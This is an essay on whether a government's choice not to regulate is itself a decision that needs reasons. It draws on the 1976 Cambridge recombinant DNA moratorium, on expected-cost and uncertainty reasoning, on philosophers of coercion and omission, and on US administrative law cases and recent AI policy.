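# Is declining to regulate a decision? Inaction, the status quo and expected cost

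## What does it mean to call inaction a neutral default?

In debates about regulation, people often treat inaction as a neutral default, meaning an option that needs no justification and has no cost of its own. Inaction here means leaving the existing rules unchanged when a new rule was available. Scholars in law, economics and decision theory have long disputed whether inaction is neutral in this sense, and the dispute is hardest to avoid when a hazard is new and nobody can say how likely the worst outcome is.

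The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, faced such a hazard in the summer of 1976. Harvard University planned to renovate a laboratory for work with recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different species and putting the result into living cells, usually bacteria. Critics feared that an altered bacterium would escape and spread disease. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned of "a creation that slips beyond control", as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts, and a local weekly reported that no Harvard official could guarantee the laboratory's safety. Experts did not settle the matter, since Nobel laureates took both sides, according to Cambridge Day (2026). Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had pioneered the method and been among the first to voice concern about it, wrote to the council that the extent and certainty of the risks were "largely conjectural".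 Berg (1976) asked the city to help monitor compliance with the new federal safety guidelines instead of suppressing the research.

On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. It covered only the experiments that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research, had put in its two most dangerous classes. Other gene work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology continued, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained. The city later extended the moratorium by three months. A board of residents heard 75 hours of testimony, and in February 1977 the council voted unanimously to let the research proceed under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

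Suppose the council had let the matter drop in July. On one view, that would have been as much a choice as voting for a ban, and the council would have owed the residents its reasons. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, who study the governance of technology, take this view of artificial intelligence in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026): "Not acting is not just a pause but a decision". On the opposing view, the status quo stands until somebody proves a case against it, and a government does not have to justify waiting for that proof.

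Some arguments for waiting give a reason for inaction, though they can sound like the view that inaction needs none. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, borrows from finance the idea that the freedom to invest later is itself worth something, and applies it to AI bills. It quotes the economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan, who describe the choice as one between "adopting now or deferring the decision until later".

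### Three meanings of "default"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "default", which can mean what happens if nobody acts, who must prove their case, or the baseline for measuring costs.

The fallback is what happens if nobody acts, and identifying it is a matter of prediction. If the Cambridge council had adjourned on 7 July without a vote, Harvard would presumably have gone ahead under the NIH guidelines, which were two weeks old. Calling that outcome the fallback does not imply that it is good. The fallback can also be reversed by procedure. Because the moratorium ran for only three months, the experiments could have resumed in October unless its supporters won an extension. If the council had instead passed a ban with no end date, inaction would have kept the laboratories shut.

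A presumption is a rule that one side wins unless the other meets a stated burden of proof. In a criminal trial, for example, the defendant goes free unless the prosecution proves guilt. The dispute over recombinant DNA had no agreed presumption, and people argued openly about what it should be. The *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which sets reviewers' comments beside the draft NIH rules, includes a remark by the ethicist Daniel Callahan on whether scientists must show that there is no harm or the public must show that there is. Callahan gave the benefit of the doubt to the "worriers". He argued that nobody has a moral duty to do this research, while everybody has a duty not to do harm. He still found the draft guidelines reasonable, so putting the burden on researchers need not lead to a ban. Berg leaned the other way and said that calling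 the benefits hypothetical and the risks real was "sophistry bordering on dishonesty", and that the guidelines already went further than any scientific evidence required.

The zero point from which costs are counted is a matter of bookkeeping. Suppose a city council expects laboratory accidents to cost $10 million without a rule, and expects a rule to reduce that to $3 million but add $4 million in costs from delayed research. A councillor who counts from the no-rule option will say that the rule costs $4 million and saves $7 million. A councillor who counts from a city with no accidents and no delays will say that the rule costs $7 million and that having no rule costs $10 million. Both find the rule $3 million better. Moving the zero point changes which options appear to have a cost, but it doesn't change the comparison between them, provided that every cost is counted. Counting from the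 no-rule option therefore doesn't show that having no rule is free.

In Cambridge, the research would go ahead if the city did nothing, but that didn't settle who had to make their case or what baseline to measure costs from. Under Callahan's presumption, the researchers still had to make theirs. A resident whose baseline was a city without altered bacteria would have counted the new laboratory as a cost, while a biologist whose baseline was active research would have counted the moratorium as one. Someone who says "the default is to allow it" may mean that the activity goes ahead if no one acts, that its opponents must make the case against it, or that costs should be measured from a world where it is allowed. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the other two.

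In US federal practice, inaction is the default if nobody makes the case for a rule, but agencies are still expected to assess its consequences. Under *Executive Order 12866*, which President Clinton signed in 1993, agencies should issue only those regulations that the law requires, that are needed to interpret the law, or that "compelling public need" makes necessary. They should also assess the costs and benefits of the available options, "including the alternative of not regulating". The White House still requires such analysis, though Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argue that it should stop doing so for tax and transfer rules, as Speck (2026) reports in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*.

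### The status quo of the law and the status quo of the world

In July 1976, "keep the status quo" could mean two conflicting things in Cambridge. The city had no rule of its own on recombinant DNA, and Harvard's new laboratory did not yet exist. If the council left the law alone, Harvard would build the laboratory. The moratorium changed the law in order to keep some other things as they were. Each side could therefore honestly claim to be defending the status quo.

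It was also unclear which present state to defend. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) covers the period just before, when scientists had voluntarily suspended some of the work in 1974 until they could agree on precautions. Someone who took that pause as normal would see the Harvard laboratory as a departure, while someone who took the ordinary freedom of research as normal would see the pause as one. The biologist David Baltimore pointed out that DNA had been recombining in nature for aeons, which makes the laboratory look like a small addition to the status quo. Another biologist, Robert Sinsheimer, thought that the research multiplied the opportunities for dangerous combinations by "many, many orders of magnitude" and that nobody could undo a release, whereas a government could at least stop the production of a pesticide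 such as DDT.

A law can stay the same for years while the technology it governs spreads. Science for the People, an activist group of scientists, wanted the risks reassessed before "intellectual and economic investment" in the technique grew larger, presumably because a rule is easier to impose on one unbuilt laboratory than on an industry. Today 130 biotechnology companies hold permits for biological research in Cambridge. A city code that didn't mention the subject would be the same in a town with one planned laboratory as in a town with 130 firms, but it would permit very different things. *Radical Optionality*, an analysis of AI governance, calls this the "pacing problem", in which technology often changes faster than legislatures and courts can adapt. AI adds a further difficulty because even a system's developers may not know at first what it can do.

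A rule can also change when the body that made it does nothing. The Cambridge City Council's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* required every recombinant DNA experiment in the city to follow the NIH guidelines of September 1976 "or any amendment thereof". Whenever the NIH amended its guidelines, the rule in Cambridge could change without a council vote.

Government economists measure a rule's effects from a baseline, which is what the world would probably be like without the rule, "not just now but in the future", as the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, puts it. A baseline is therefore a forecast, and present conditions are a poor substitute for it. An agency that assumes the hazard will stay at its present size has in effect predicted that the technology will stop growing. Agencies often handle the baseline badly.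 The Mercatus Center graded their treatment of it from 0 to 5, and the average for 2008 to 2010 was 2.4. Of 72 rules, four scored zero, meaning that the baseline was unclear or missing, and fifteen scored one, meaning that the agency asserted a baseline with no analysis or evidence. The guidance that sets the standard, a budget-office document called Circular A-4, was revised in 2023 and has since changed back. An order of the White House (2025) told the budget office to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the one from 2003.

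### Probability, expected cost and uncertainty

At the first Cambridge hearing, Vellucci asked the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. The recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* opens with this exchange. A bigger obstacle was that the scientists answered in terms of probability when asked whether there was zero risk, which was poorly received, according to Cambridge Day.

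A probability is a number from 0, for something that cannot happen, to 1, for something that is certain. "Zero risk" means a probability of 0, which hardly any activity reaches, so an honest scientist could not promise it, and the refusal sounded like an admission of danger. A council can instead weigh a small chance of something terrible against a sure but modest loss. The usual way to do this is to compare expected costs. An option's expected cost is the sum of the costs of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

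The invented $10 million from before could come from a one-in-a-thousand chance, without a rule, of an outbreak that costs $10 billion. The city will pay either nothing or $10 billion, and $10 million is the average cost if a great many cities took the same gamble. With a rule, the chance of the outbreak falls to three in ten thousand, which gives an expected cost of $3 million, and the delay adds $4 million, for a total of $7 million. Each option has an expected cost, including leaving the rules unchanged. If the outbreak were much less likely, the delay would cost more than the added safety was worth. The threshold probability is the point at which the better choice switches.

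The expected cost of a decision depends on the evidence available when it is made. Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to recombinant DNA research, in Cambridge or anywhere else, in the decades since 1976. That is good evidence about the hazard, but the city's councillors did not have it then. A single good outcome also does not show that the odds were good.

It is harder to say where the one-in-a-thousand probability comes from. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, which people tend to conflate in ordinary speech. Under risk, the probabilities are known or measurable, as when a person draws a ball from an urn that holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Under what is now called Knightian uncertainty, a person can list the possible outcomes but has no reliable probabilities for them, as when the urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown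 mixture.

The DNA hazard was partly risk and partly uncertainty. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who commented on the draft guidelines, split it into the probability that an organism escapes, the probability that it survives outside, and the probability that it then does harm. The drafters set a figure for survival: in the more secure of the laboratory strains under development, fewer than one in a hundred million bacteria were to be able to maintain the foreign DNA in natural conditions. They chose that figure because laboratories could test it. There was no comparable figure for harm. A disaster required all three steps, so its probability was unknown as long as the probability of any one step was, although the tiny figure for survival limited how high it could be for any single organism. Philip Handler proposed to fill the gap by having the NIH run the most worrying experiments in its most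 secure facilities, which would have turned some of the uncertainty into risk.

Even Knight's distinction assumes that someone has listed the possible outcomes correctly. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the research from the start, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate was almost entirely about accidental release and ignored deliberate misuse. In an older example from Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, authorities in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour, but neglected the boilers, which exploded.

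Theorists disagree about whether a person under Knightian uncertainty should substitute a best guess for the missing probability and still use expected cost, or decide by some other rule. Cambridge's city manager, James Sullivan, faced a more practical version of this problem. He refused to fill the review board with biologists because the question had reached the city only because scientists disagreed, and a knowledgeable biologist without a preconceived view would be hard to find (Sullivan 1976). His list of nine people included a structural engineer, a nurse and a former mayor.

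## Is declining to regulate a decision in the same sense as regulating?

If the Cambridge council had voted down the moratorium in July 1976, or adjourned without a vote, Harvard would have gone ahead with its laboratory. The neighbours would have faced the same risk either way. People who call inaction a decision usually begin from cases like this, where not choosing has the same result as one of the choices.

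In the *Pensées*, the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal imagines a reader who would rather not bet on whether God exists. He replies that the reader must bet, because "you are embarked". A person who never makes up their mind lives without faith, as an unbeliever does, and risks the same loss.

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the American philosopher William James called an option "forced" when a person cannot avoid both alternatives. The choice between going out with an umbrella and going out without one is not forced, because a person can stay at home. The choice between accepting a truth and going without it is forced, because anyone who hesitates goes without it in the meantime. James compared the hesitant to a man who keeps putting off a proposal because he is not certain that the woman will prove to be an angel. He loses her as surely as if he had married someone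 else. James concluded that scepticism is "option of a certain particular kind of risk". Similarly, a council that waits for proof of harm avoids the risk of restricting harmless research but accepts the risk of allowing harmful research.

Whether an option is forced depends on how people describe it. The Cambridge council did not face a forced option between banning the research and endorsing it, since it chose a temporary and partial moratorium. The option of adopting a new rule today or leaving the rules as they are is forced, but only as a matter of logic, and a government faces it every day on every subject. James thought that most scientific questions were not forced, because a physicist can usually suspend judgement about a theory without losing much. He made an exception for law courts, which have to settle a case on the best evidence available. Unlike a court, a city council can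 let a matter drop, but the neighbours live with the result whether or not it acts.

An adjournment and a vote against also differ politically, because a recorded vote lets residents see who was responsible and ask them why.

### The rules that are already there

A defender of inaction could accept all of this and still say that the government does nothing when it makes no rule. On this view, Harvard builds a laboratory, the neighbours put up with it, and the state is not involved.

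Robert Hale, a lawyer and economist at Columbia University, attacked this picture in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), a review of a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver. Carver wanted the government to prevent violence and deception, enforce contracts, regulate monopoly prices, run lighthouses and otherwise leave industry mostly alone. Hale argued that such a state coerces people more than it seems to. When it protects a property right, it leaves the owner alone but forces everybody else to keep away from the property unless the owner consents. This goes well beyond preventing violence, because the law forbids even a peaceful stranger to use what someone else owns.

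The owner can lift this prohibition for a price. Hale gives the example of a person who pays five cents for legal permission to eat a particular bag of peanuts. The law also forbids a worker with no property to eat food, farm land or make goods with machines that belong to others. The worker therefore takes a job on an owner's terms, although the power to quit gives workers some counter-pressure. Hale concluded that property law coerces people into factory work, and that "statesmen cannot avoid interfering with economic matters" and can choose only which set of rules to enforce.

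Hale's argument implies that even with no rule on recombinant DNA, Cambridge had many laws that applied to the research. A neighbour who feared the bacteria could not lawfully walk into the laboratory and switch off the incubators, and the police would have removed anyone who tried. If a bacterium had escaped and made people ill, they could have sued.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein carried this idea into constitutional law in "Lochner's Legacy" (1987). In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that limited bakers to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week. *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (Bernstein, 2003) summarises Sunstein as holding that the judges' main error was to see markets under the common law as part of nature and to use them as the baseline for judging legislation. Bernstein, a legal historian, argues that this is bad history. In his account, the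 judges did not think that the common law was natural or try to protect a natural distribution of wealth, and the Court later abandoned *Lochner* for reasons other than recognising a false baseline. Sunstein conceded that the article was not a work of legal history, but still saw a close connection between common-law baselines and the Court's decisions. Hale's argument does not depend on who is right, because police and courts enforce property law today whatever judges believed in 1905.

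*Are Markets Coercive?*, by the philosopher Matt Zwolinski, raises a more damaging objection. The state also protects people's bodies by forcing others to keep away. If using force in this way makes property coercive, then a person who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the dying patient who needs it. Hale could have accepted this, since he insisted that to call an act coercive "is not by any means to condemn it". But if every legal arrangement is coercive, calling one coercive is no reason to prefer another. Hale's argument does establish that a defender of inaction cannot say that the state uses no force when it makes no new rule. The defender can still argue that property and contract law work better than the proposed rule.

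Willems makes a similar case about artificial intelligence in *Not Regulating AI Is Still a Regulatory Choice*. Without a statute on AI, American courts apply the law of copyright, defamation, consumer protection and negligence, and must decide whether a harmful answer from a chatbot counts as a defective product. A company that cannot predict the rulings may refuse a whole category of useful requests. Existing law can therefore restrict a technology more than a new statute would, particularly if the statute limited liability, as Section 230 does for websites by protecting them from many claims over what their users post.

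### Acts, omissions and the state

Many people think it is worse to push someone into a pond than to fail to pull them out. Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) argued that this distinction between acts and omissions fails for governments. They took the death penalty as a hard case and assumed, for the sake of argument, that it deters murder. One study they cited estimated that each execution prevented eighteen murders. On that assumption, a state that abolishes the death penalty spares some murderers and lets a larger number of innocent people die. The natural reply is that the state carries out executions but only fails to prevent murders.

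Sunstein and Vermeule answered that a government cannot avoid having some policy on murder. Suppose it can choose between two sets of policies that are identical except that one includes the death penalty. A government that keeps the set without it, even by leaving old statutes in place, has chosen a policy as much as one that adopts executions. They imagine an absolute monarch who defines homicide, sets the limits of self-defence and fixes the penalties. When her subjects kill each other, she claims a private person's freedom not to get involved. The claim makes no sense, because she wrote the rules they live under.

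They then considered the reasons people give for the distinction between individuals' acts and omissions. Someone who harms others seems to show a worse character than someone who fails to help, and a duty to help everybody would leave no room for private life. Neither reason applies easily to officials, who cannot complain that their liberty suffers when citizens ask them to prevent deaths at work. A third reason, that no legal system can trace the consequences of everything people fail to do, applies more readily to governments. Sunstein and Vermeule accept a version of it when they explain why judges seldom review government inaction, but they deny that it protects the inaction from moral criticism.

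The evidence for the factual assumption behind their example is weak. In 2012 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that existing studies could not show whether the death penalty raises, lowers or does not affect the murder rate. But the argument about governments does not depend on this assumption, and its critics have mostly objected on moral grounds.

Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, agrees that governments have special moral duties but denies that this makes an undeterred private murder morally equivalent to an execution, in which the state kills on purpose. According to *Killing in Good Conscience* (New Criminal Law Review), treating the two as equivalent would justify other injustices by the state as well as executions.

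Lee's *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* grants that a government cannot avoid acting, but replies that the important distinction, for many moral philosophers, is between doing harm and allowing it. Following the philosopher Philippa Foot, Lee distinguishes starting a sequence of events that kills people from letting one continue. A city council that repeals a ban on an experiment has acted, but if the experiment goes wrong, the laboratory has done the harm and the council has allowed it. So even if every refusal to make a rule is an act, a city's responsibility for an accident at Harvard may differ from its responsibility for one in a laboratory that the city runs itself.

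Lee does not think that this excuses the state, because the state owes its residents protection. He illustrates the difficulty with an adaptation of the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a prisoner can free her five children from a camp only by shooting another inmate. She must either break a duty not to kill or fail in a duty to protect her children. A government likewise must both protect people from crime and respect limits on its own power, such as the standard of proof in criminal trials. Lee concludes that these duties really do conflict, but that the conflict does not oblige the state to execute people.

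Lee also uses speed limits to suggest that the opposing argument, without some limit, proves too much. Congress repealed federal speed limits in 1995, and many states then raised theirs. One study attributed 12,545 road deaths over the next ten years to the repeal. If a government kills whenever its policy leads to deaths, then Congress killed those people, and even an absurdly low speed limit would seem to be a moral duty. But this objection works only if "decision" means "killing". The repeal was plainly a decision, and Congress owed the public reasons for it, which could have included shorter journeys and the states' freedom to set their own limits.

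### From choice to reasons

Someone who picks tea over coffee has made a choice but owes nobody an explanation. To show that inaction needs reasons, we therefore need more than the fact that it is a choice. We also need the premise that officials owe people an account of how they use their power over them. Most defenders of inaction already rely on this premise when they demand that regulators justify new rules. If a city owes Harvard an explanation for stopping a laboratory, it is hard to see why it would owe the neighbours none for letting the laboratory open. A defender might reply that stopping Harvard restricts someone's freedom and that letting it proceed does not. Hale would dispute that, but even if it is true, it is a reason for leaving the rules alone, and someone has to state and defend it. A short reason may be enough, such as "We have two inspectors and a worse problem elsewhere."

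A decision that must be justified may still be the right one. An acquittal is an official decision, and courts acquit some guilty people because they require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Sunstein and Vermeule argue that this standard is justified because false convictions do much more damage than false acquittals. They say that rejecting the distinction between acts and omissions "only begins the analysis". A government that builds a large highway can predict that some workers will die, and may still be right to build it.

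Calling inaction a choice does not make it as blameworthy as causing the harm. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), county social workers had recorded signs for months that four-year-old Joshua DeShaney was being abused, but they left him at home, and his father beat him until he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not oblige the county to protect him from his father. Whether or not the ruling was right, leaving the boy at home was a decision that called for an explanation, but most people would still blame the father more.

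The economist Richard Zeckhauser goes further, with a maxim that errors of commission should weigh the same as errors of omission. Frankel (2021), in *Errors of omission vs. commission in environmental policy*, explains it with the example of a dying patient who could have an operation with a 90% chance of curing them and a 10% chance of killing them at once. A surgeon who took "first, do no harm" literally would give errors of omission zero weight, refuse to operate and let the patient die.

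A person can reject Zeckhauser's equal weights and still give some weight to the harm of inaction. Suppose someone thinks that a death caused by the surgeon is five times as bad as a death from the disease. Operating then has an expected cost of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and not operating has a cost of 1, because the patient is sure to die. The surgeon should still operate. Only someone who thinks that a death caused by surgery is more than ten times as bad would conclude otherwise. So people who disagree about how much worse it is to cause harm can often agree about what to do, provided they count the harm of doing nothing rather than treating inaction as a neutral default.

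Frankel accepts "do no harm" as a reminder to surgeons who are too quick to operate. He objects when governments apply a similar rule to new technologies and forget the known harms of the old ones, as he thinks some did with genetically modified crops. Doing without such crops can mean more insecticide and, in poor countries, food shortages. In *Regulation and the Risk of Inaction*, a chapter on self-driving cars, Smith similarly proposes that regulators examine conventional driving as closely as automated driving. Both arguments can hold even if a regulator who delays a safer car is less guilty than a reckless driver.

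### Refusing and never looking

Any city leaves thousands of subjects without a rule, and for nearly all of them nobody has proposed one. In 1972 Cambridge had no rule on recombinant DNA, but scientists had barely invented the technique, and it would be odd to say that the councillors had decided to permit it. By July 1976 they had heard witnesses and had a motion in front of them. Sunstein and Vermeule write that governments "always and necessarily" face a choice among policies. Some other policy was indeed always possible, but that does not mean anyone compared the two. A council that has refused a rule can explain why, but one that never considered a rule has no reasons to give, and residents can only ask why it didn't and insist that it does.

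Many cases fall between these, because officials can know about a hazard and keep it off the agenda, which from outside may look exactly like not having noticed it. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, describes how US federal agencies decide what to work on. Courts, Congress, the White House, interest groups and emergencies all make demands on their limited staff and money, and cost-benefit analysis has no formal part in setting their priorities. The White House office that reviews major regulations examines an agency's analysis after the agency has decided to write a rule. In Livermore's view, the most consequential decision about catastrophic risks is "the choice not to act", and nobody applies cost-benefit analysis to it. He proposes that the office regularly review which hazards agencies have neglected. George W. Bush's administration tried something similar on a smaller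 scale, when the office sent "prompt letters" suggesting worthwhile rules that agencies were not pursuing.

### What US law requires

How much explanation American courts demand from an agency depends largely on whether it is repealing a rule, refusing to make one or declining to enforce one.

Repealing a rule requires the most justification. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic seatbelts, and in 1981, under a new president, it withdrew the order. It reasoned that manufacturers planned to meet the rule almost entirely with automatic belts that passengers could detach, so the rule might cost about a billion dollars and save few lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the carmakers argued that judges should treat the repeal as leniently as a refusal to make the rule. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding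 that any presumption in the statute was "not against safety regulation, but against changes in current policy" that the evidence did not justify. The justices unanimously faulted the department for never considering a rule that required airbags alone. The status quo that the Court protected was the existing law, in this case a regulation. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Court added that an agency changing its policy need not show that the new policy is better than the old one, only that it knows it is changing course and has good reasons.

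Declining to enforce a rule requires the least justification. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners awaiting lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop states from using drugs that it had not approved for executions. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume that they cannot review such refusals, because an agency has to weigh its staff, its budget and its chance of success, much as a prosecutor does. The Court added that an agency that refuses to act generally does not exercise "its coercive power over an individual's liberty or property rights". Hale rejected a similar view in 1923, but the argument about resources does not depend on that view. Congress can override the presumption by telling an agency when it must enforce, and the Court left open whether the presumption would apply if an agency abandoned its duties altogether.

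A refusal to make a rule falls in between. In 1999 a group of organisations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The EPA refused in 2003, arguing that it lacked the authority and that regulating at that time would be unwise even if it had it. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that courts can review such a denial, although with great deference to the agency. The Court distinguished these denials from decisions not to enforce because denials are rarer, turn more often on questions of law and come with a public explanation. The majority found that the EPA had offered "no reasoned explanation for its refusal to decide" whether greenhouse gases contribute to climate change. Some remaining uncertainty did not justify that refusal, and if the science was too uncertain for any reasoned judgement,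 the agency had to say so.

The Court did not order the EPA to regulate, but in 2009 the agency found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and it then set limits for vehicles. In February 2026 it rescinded both the finding and the limits, arguing that the Clean Air Act does not authorise them, and opponents sued. Under *State Farm*, the agency has to defend that reversal as an action and cannot simply say that it has stopped regulating.

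An agency has to respond to a petition for regulation even if it has never examined the subject. Without a petition, or a statute that requires a specific step, an outsider usually has nothing to challenge. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that people can sue over an agency's failure to act only when the agency has not taken a specific action that the law requires.

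Environmental review has a similar gap, because federal agencies must study the effects of inaction only as an alternative to a proposed action. The National Environmental Policy Act requires them to study the effects of their major actions and compare them with alternatives. Regulations of 1978 told agencies to include "the alternative of no action". Guidance from 1981 said this could mean continuing with the present management of, say, a forest, or not going ahead with a new project. Agencies also had to predict how other people would respond, so if an agency refused permission for a railway and the company would then build a road, the study had to count the extra lorries. The White House's environmental council withdrew the regulations in 2025 and confirmed the withdrawal in January 2026. The requirement survives in the statute, because in 2023 Congress added a duty to analyse the harm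 that would follow from not carrying out a proposal. In *Defenders of Wildlife v. Andrus* (1980), a federal appeals court held that the Secretary of the Interior did not need to write a study when he declined to stop Alaska from shooting wolves on federal land.

Cost-benefit guidance follows the same pattern. Circular A-4, now back in its 2003 version, tells agencies to compare a rule with a "no action" baseline. Not regulating therefore shows no costs, but the harm a rule would prevent counts as a benefit of regulating, if the agency estimates it properly. Executive Order 14192, signed in January 2025, is less even-handed. It tells agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and it limits the total cost of new rules. That limit does not include the harm from hazards that agencies leave unregulated.

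Sometimes a government can keep an activity unregulated only by passing a law. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted 215–214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Congress had passed no general AI law, and some states had begun to write theirs, so supporters who wanted fewer rules for AI companies could not get them by leaving federal law unchanged. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, which kept federal law as it was and left the states free to regulate. Later that year supporters tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so a state's AI law stays in force unless a court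 blocks it, Congress overrides it or the state changes it.

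## Why might the status quo deserve the benefit of the doubt?

Officials who leave the law unchanged owe the people affected a reason, but they need not work out a new one for every proposal. They can rely on a presumption that the present law stands until somebody proves a case against it. Some defenders of this presumption argue from costs. The American judge Frank Easterbrook compares the damage from different kinds of mistake, and Geoffrey Brennan and Alan Hamlin point to the risk in any change. Others appeal to liberty, to the knowledge built into old institutions, or to the value of free experiment, and their arguments could justify leaving the law alone even where a new rule had lower expected costs.

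### The burden on those who coerce

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg began his account of what the criminal law may forbid with a presumption in favour of liberty. Other things being equal, a legislator should leave people free rather than impose a duty on them. A city that wants to stop a woman from playing the piano at home has to justify the restriction, while she doesn't have to justify playing. In Cambridge in 1976 only the council proposed a new restriction, so by this reasoning the presumption favoured Harvard.

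The political philosopher Gerald Gaus set a heavier burden in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011). He argued that free and equal people have no natural authority over one another, so a coercive rule is legitimate only if everyone subject to it has sufficient reason, by their own values, to accept it. Each person compares the rule with having no rule on the matter, and one person with good reason to prefer no rule can defeat it. Suppose, as before, that a laboratory rule would prevent $7 million of expected accidents and cost $4 million in delayed research. The rule has the lower total cost, but it may still fail Gaus's test if the researchers bear the whole burden and gain nothing they value. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about AI, placing a burden of evidence on those who would restrict it.

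Feinberg's presumption is fairly easy to overcome. He accepted that preventing harm to other people is always a good reason for a law, and that the graver a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be to justify a prohibition. The usefulness of the dangerous activity counts against prohibiting it. A legislator who follows these maxims will weigh probability, severity and benefit, much as in a comparison of expected costs, and the presumption will decide only the close cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, some philosophers extend this reasoning to hazards whose probability nobody can estimate. They argue that a government still has a duty to prevent a harm that would be severe and is scientifically plausible.

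A calculation cannot answer Gaus's test, so the best reply concerns what "no rule" means. As Hale would have pointed out, the neighbours in Cambridge already lived under a rule, because property law forbade them to interfere with the laboratory. If a coercive rule needs a justification that everyone it binds can accept, they could ask why they should accept one that protects an activity they think might kill them. Gaus would answer that people first justify a system of property in general and only then ask about further laws. But a system that frightened neighbours had reason to accept would presumably protect them against dangerous uses of property. The dispute then becomes whether the laboratory is dangerous enough to warrant that protection, which is the question the council started with.

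### Knowledge in old institutions

The Anglo-Irish politician Edmund Burke attacked the French revolutionaries in 1790 for rebuilding a society from first principles. He thought each person's private stock of reason was small, and he advised people to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". An institution that has served for generations has survived many unrecorded tests, and the people who live under it may not be able to explain why it works.

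The best-known illustration of this idea is G. K. Chesterton's, from 1929, in which a reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser person, Chesterton wrote, would refuse permission until the reformer could say what the fence was for. The economist Friedrich Hayek described how a rule could come to serve a purpose that nobody has stated. Different groups follow different rules, the groups whose rules work well tend to prosper, and others copy them, so a surviving rule may reflect more experience than any one person has. For a new hazard, the inherited rules would include the law of negligence, which judges developed over centuries of unfamiliar dangers and which therefore has a record that a statute written by a council in one summer lacks.

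Chesterton's rule, however, only requires reformers to find out why a fence was built before they remove it. If it kept in cattle that are long gone, they can take it down. Burke also accepted reform, and thought that a state with no means of change had no means of preserving itself.

A more serious difficulty is that an institution's survival is evidence only of how it handles conditions it has already faced. Negligence law makes people pay for injuries they caused by failing to take reasonable care. That works well enough for accidents such as a runaway cart. But in 1976 it had never dealt with a genetically engineered organism, and it offers little if the damage is larger than anyone could pay for.

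The argument also applies to old rules, including strict ones. Since 1938, US law has required drug companies to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it. Someone who takes Chesterton seriously would hesitate to repeal that requirement, even though it puts the burden of proof on the innovator. Inherited knowledge is therefore a reason to be careful about changing old laws, and it supports an absence of regulation only where that absence has itself been tested.

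Hayek did not think his own argument ruled out safety rules. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he discussed a general ban on phosphorus matches, which poisoned the workers who made them. He held that no general principle could settle whether such a measure was right, and that people had to compare its total costs with the gain. He remained suspicious of these rules because he thought people underestimate one cost, the useful developments that the rules prevent.

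### Learning by trial and error

Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, bases a presumption on that last cost. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), published by the Technology Liberation Front, he defends "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new technologies and business models unless there is a specific reason to stop them. The philosopher Max More's similar "proactionary principle" asks policymakers to protect the freedom to innovate while planning for side effects. Thierer sums up both principles as treating an innovation as innocent until proven guilty.

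One argument for waiting is that nobody can list a technology's faults before people use it. Engineers find out what breaks, repair it and learn to build the next version better and more cheaply. A government that forbids the first version prevents its accidents, but also the discoveries that would have made later versions safe. Pre-emptive rules can also miss the real danger, as when authorities worried that railway passengers would suffocate and neglected the boilers. Thierer would rather rely on lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection after something goes wrong. He makes an exception for some harms, such as those that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, and he includes autonomous weapons among them.

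People can learn from a failure only if they notice it, trace it to its cause and can still do better. A drone crash meets these conditions within minutes. With asbestos, it was often too late to prevent severe damage by the time scientists had established the link to lung disease. The case for experimenting is even weaker when the experimenter keeps the profits and other people suffer from the failures.

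Thierer also wants critics to prove a risk before a government restricts a technology. For a slow or hidden hazard, the only conclusive proof may be the harm itself, so a restriction would come too late to prevent it. His exception for catastrophes does not quite solve the problem, because people disagree about whether a new technology belongs in it.

People can also gain knowledge under a rule. Cambridge let the research go ahead under containment, so biologists could learn from their mistakes without letting the bacteria out. The value of experiment is therefore a good argument against banning laboratory work but a poor one against requiring secure laboratories.

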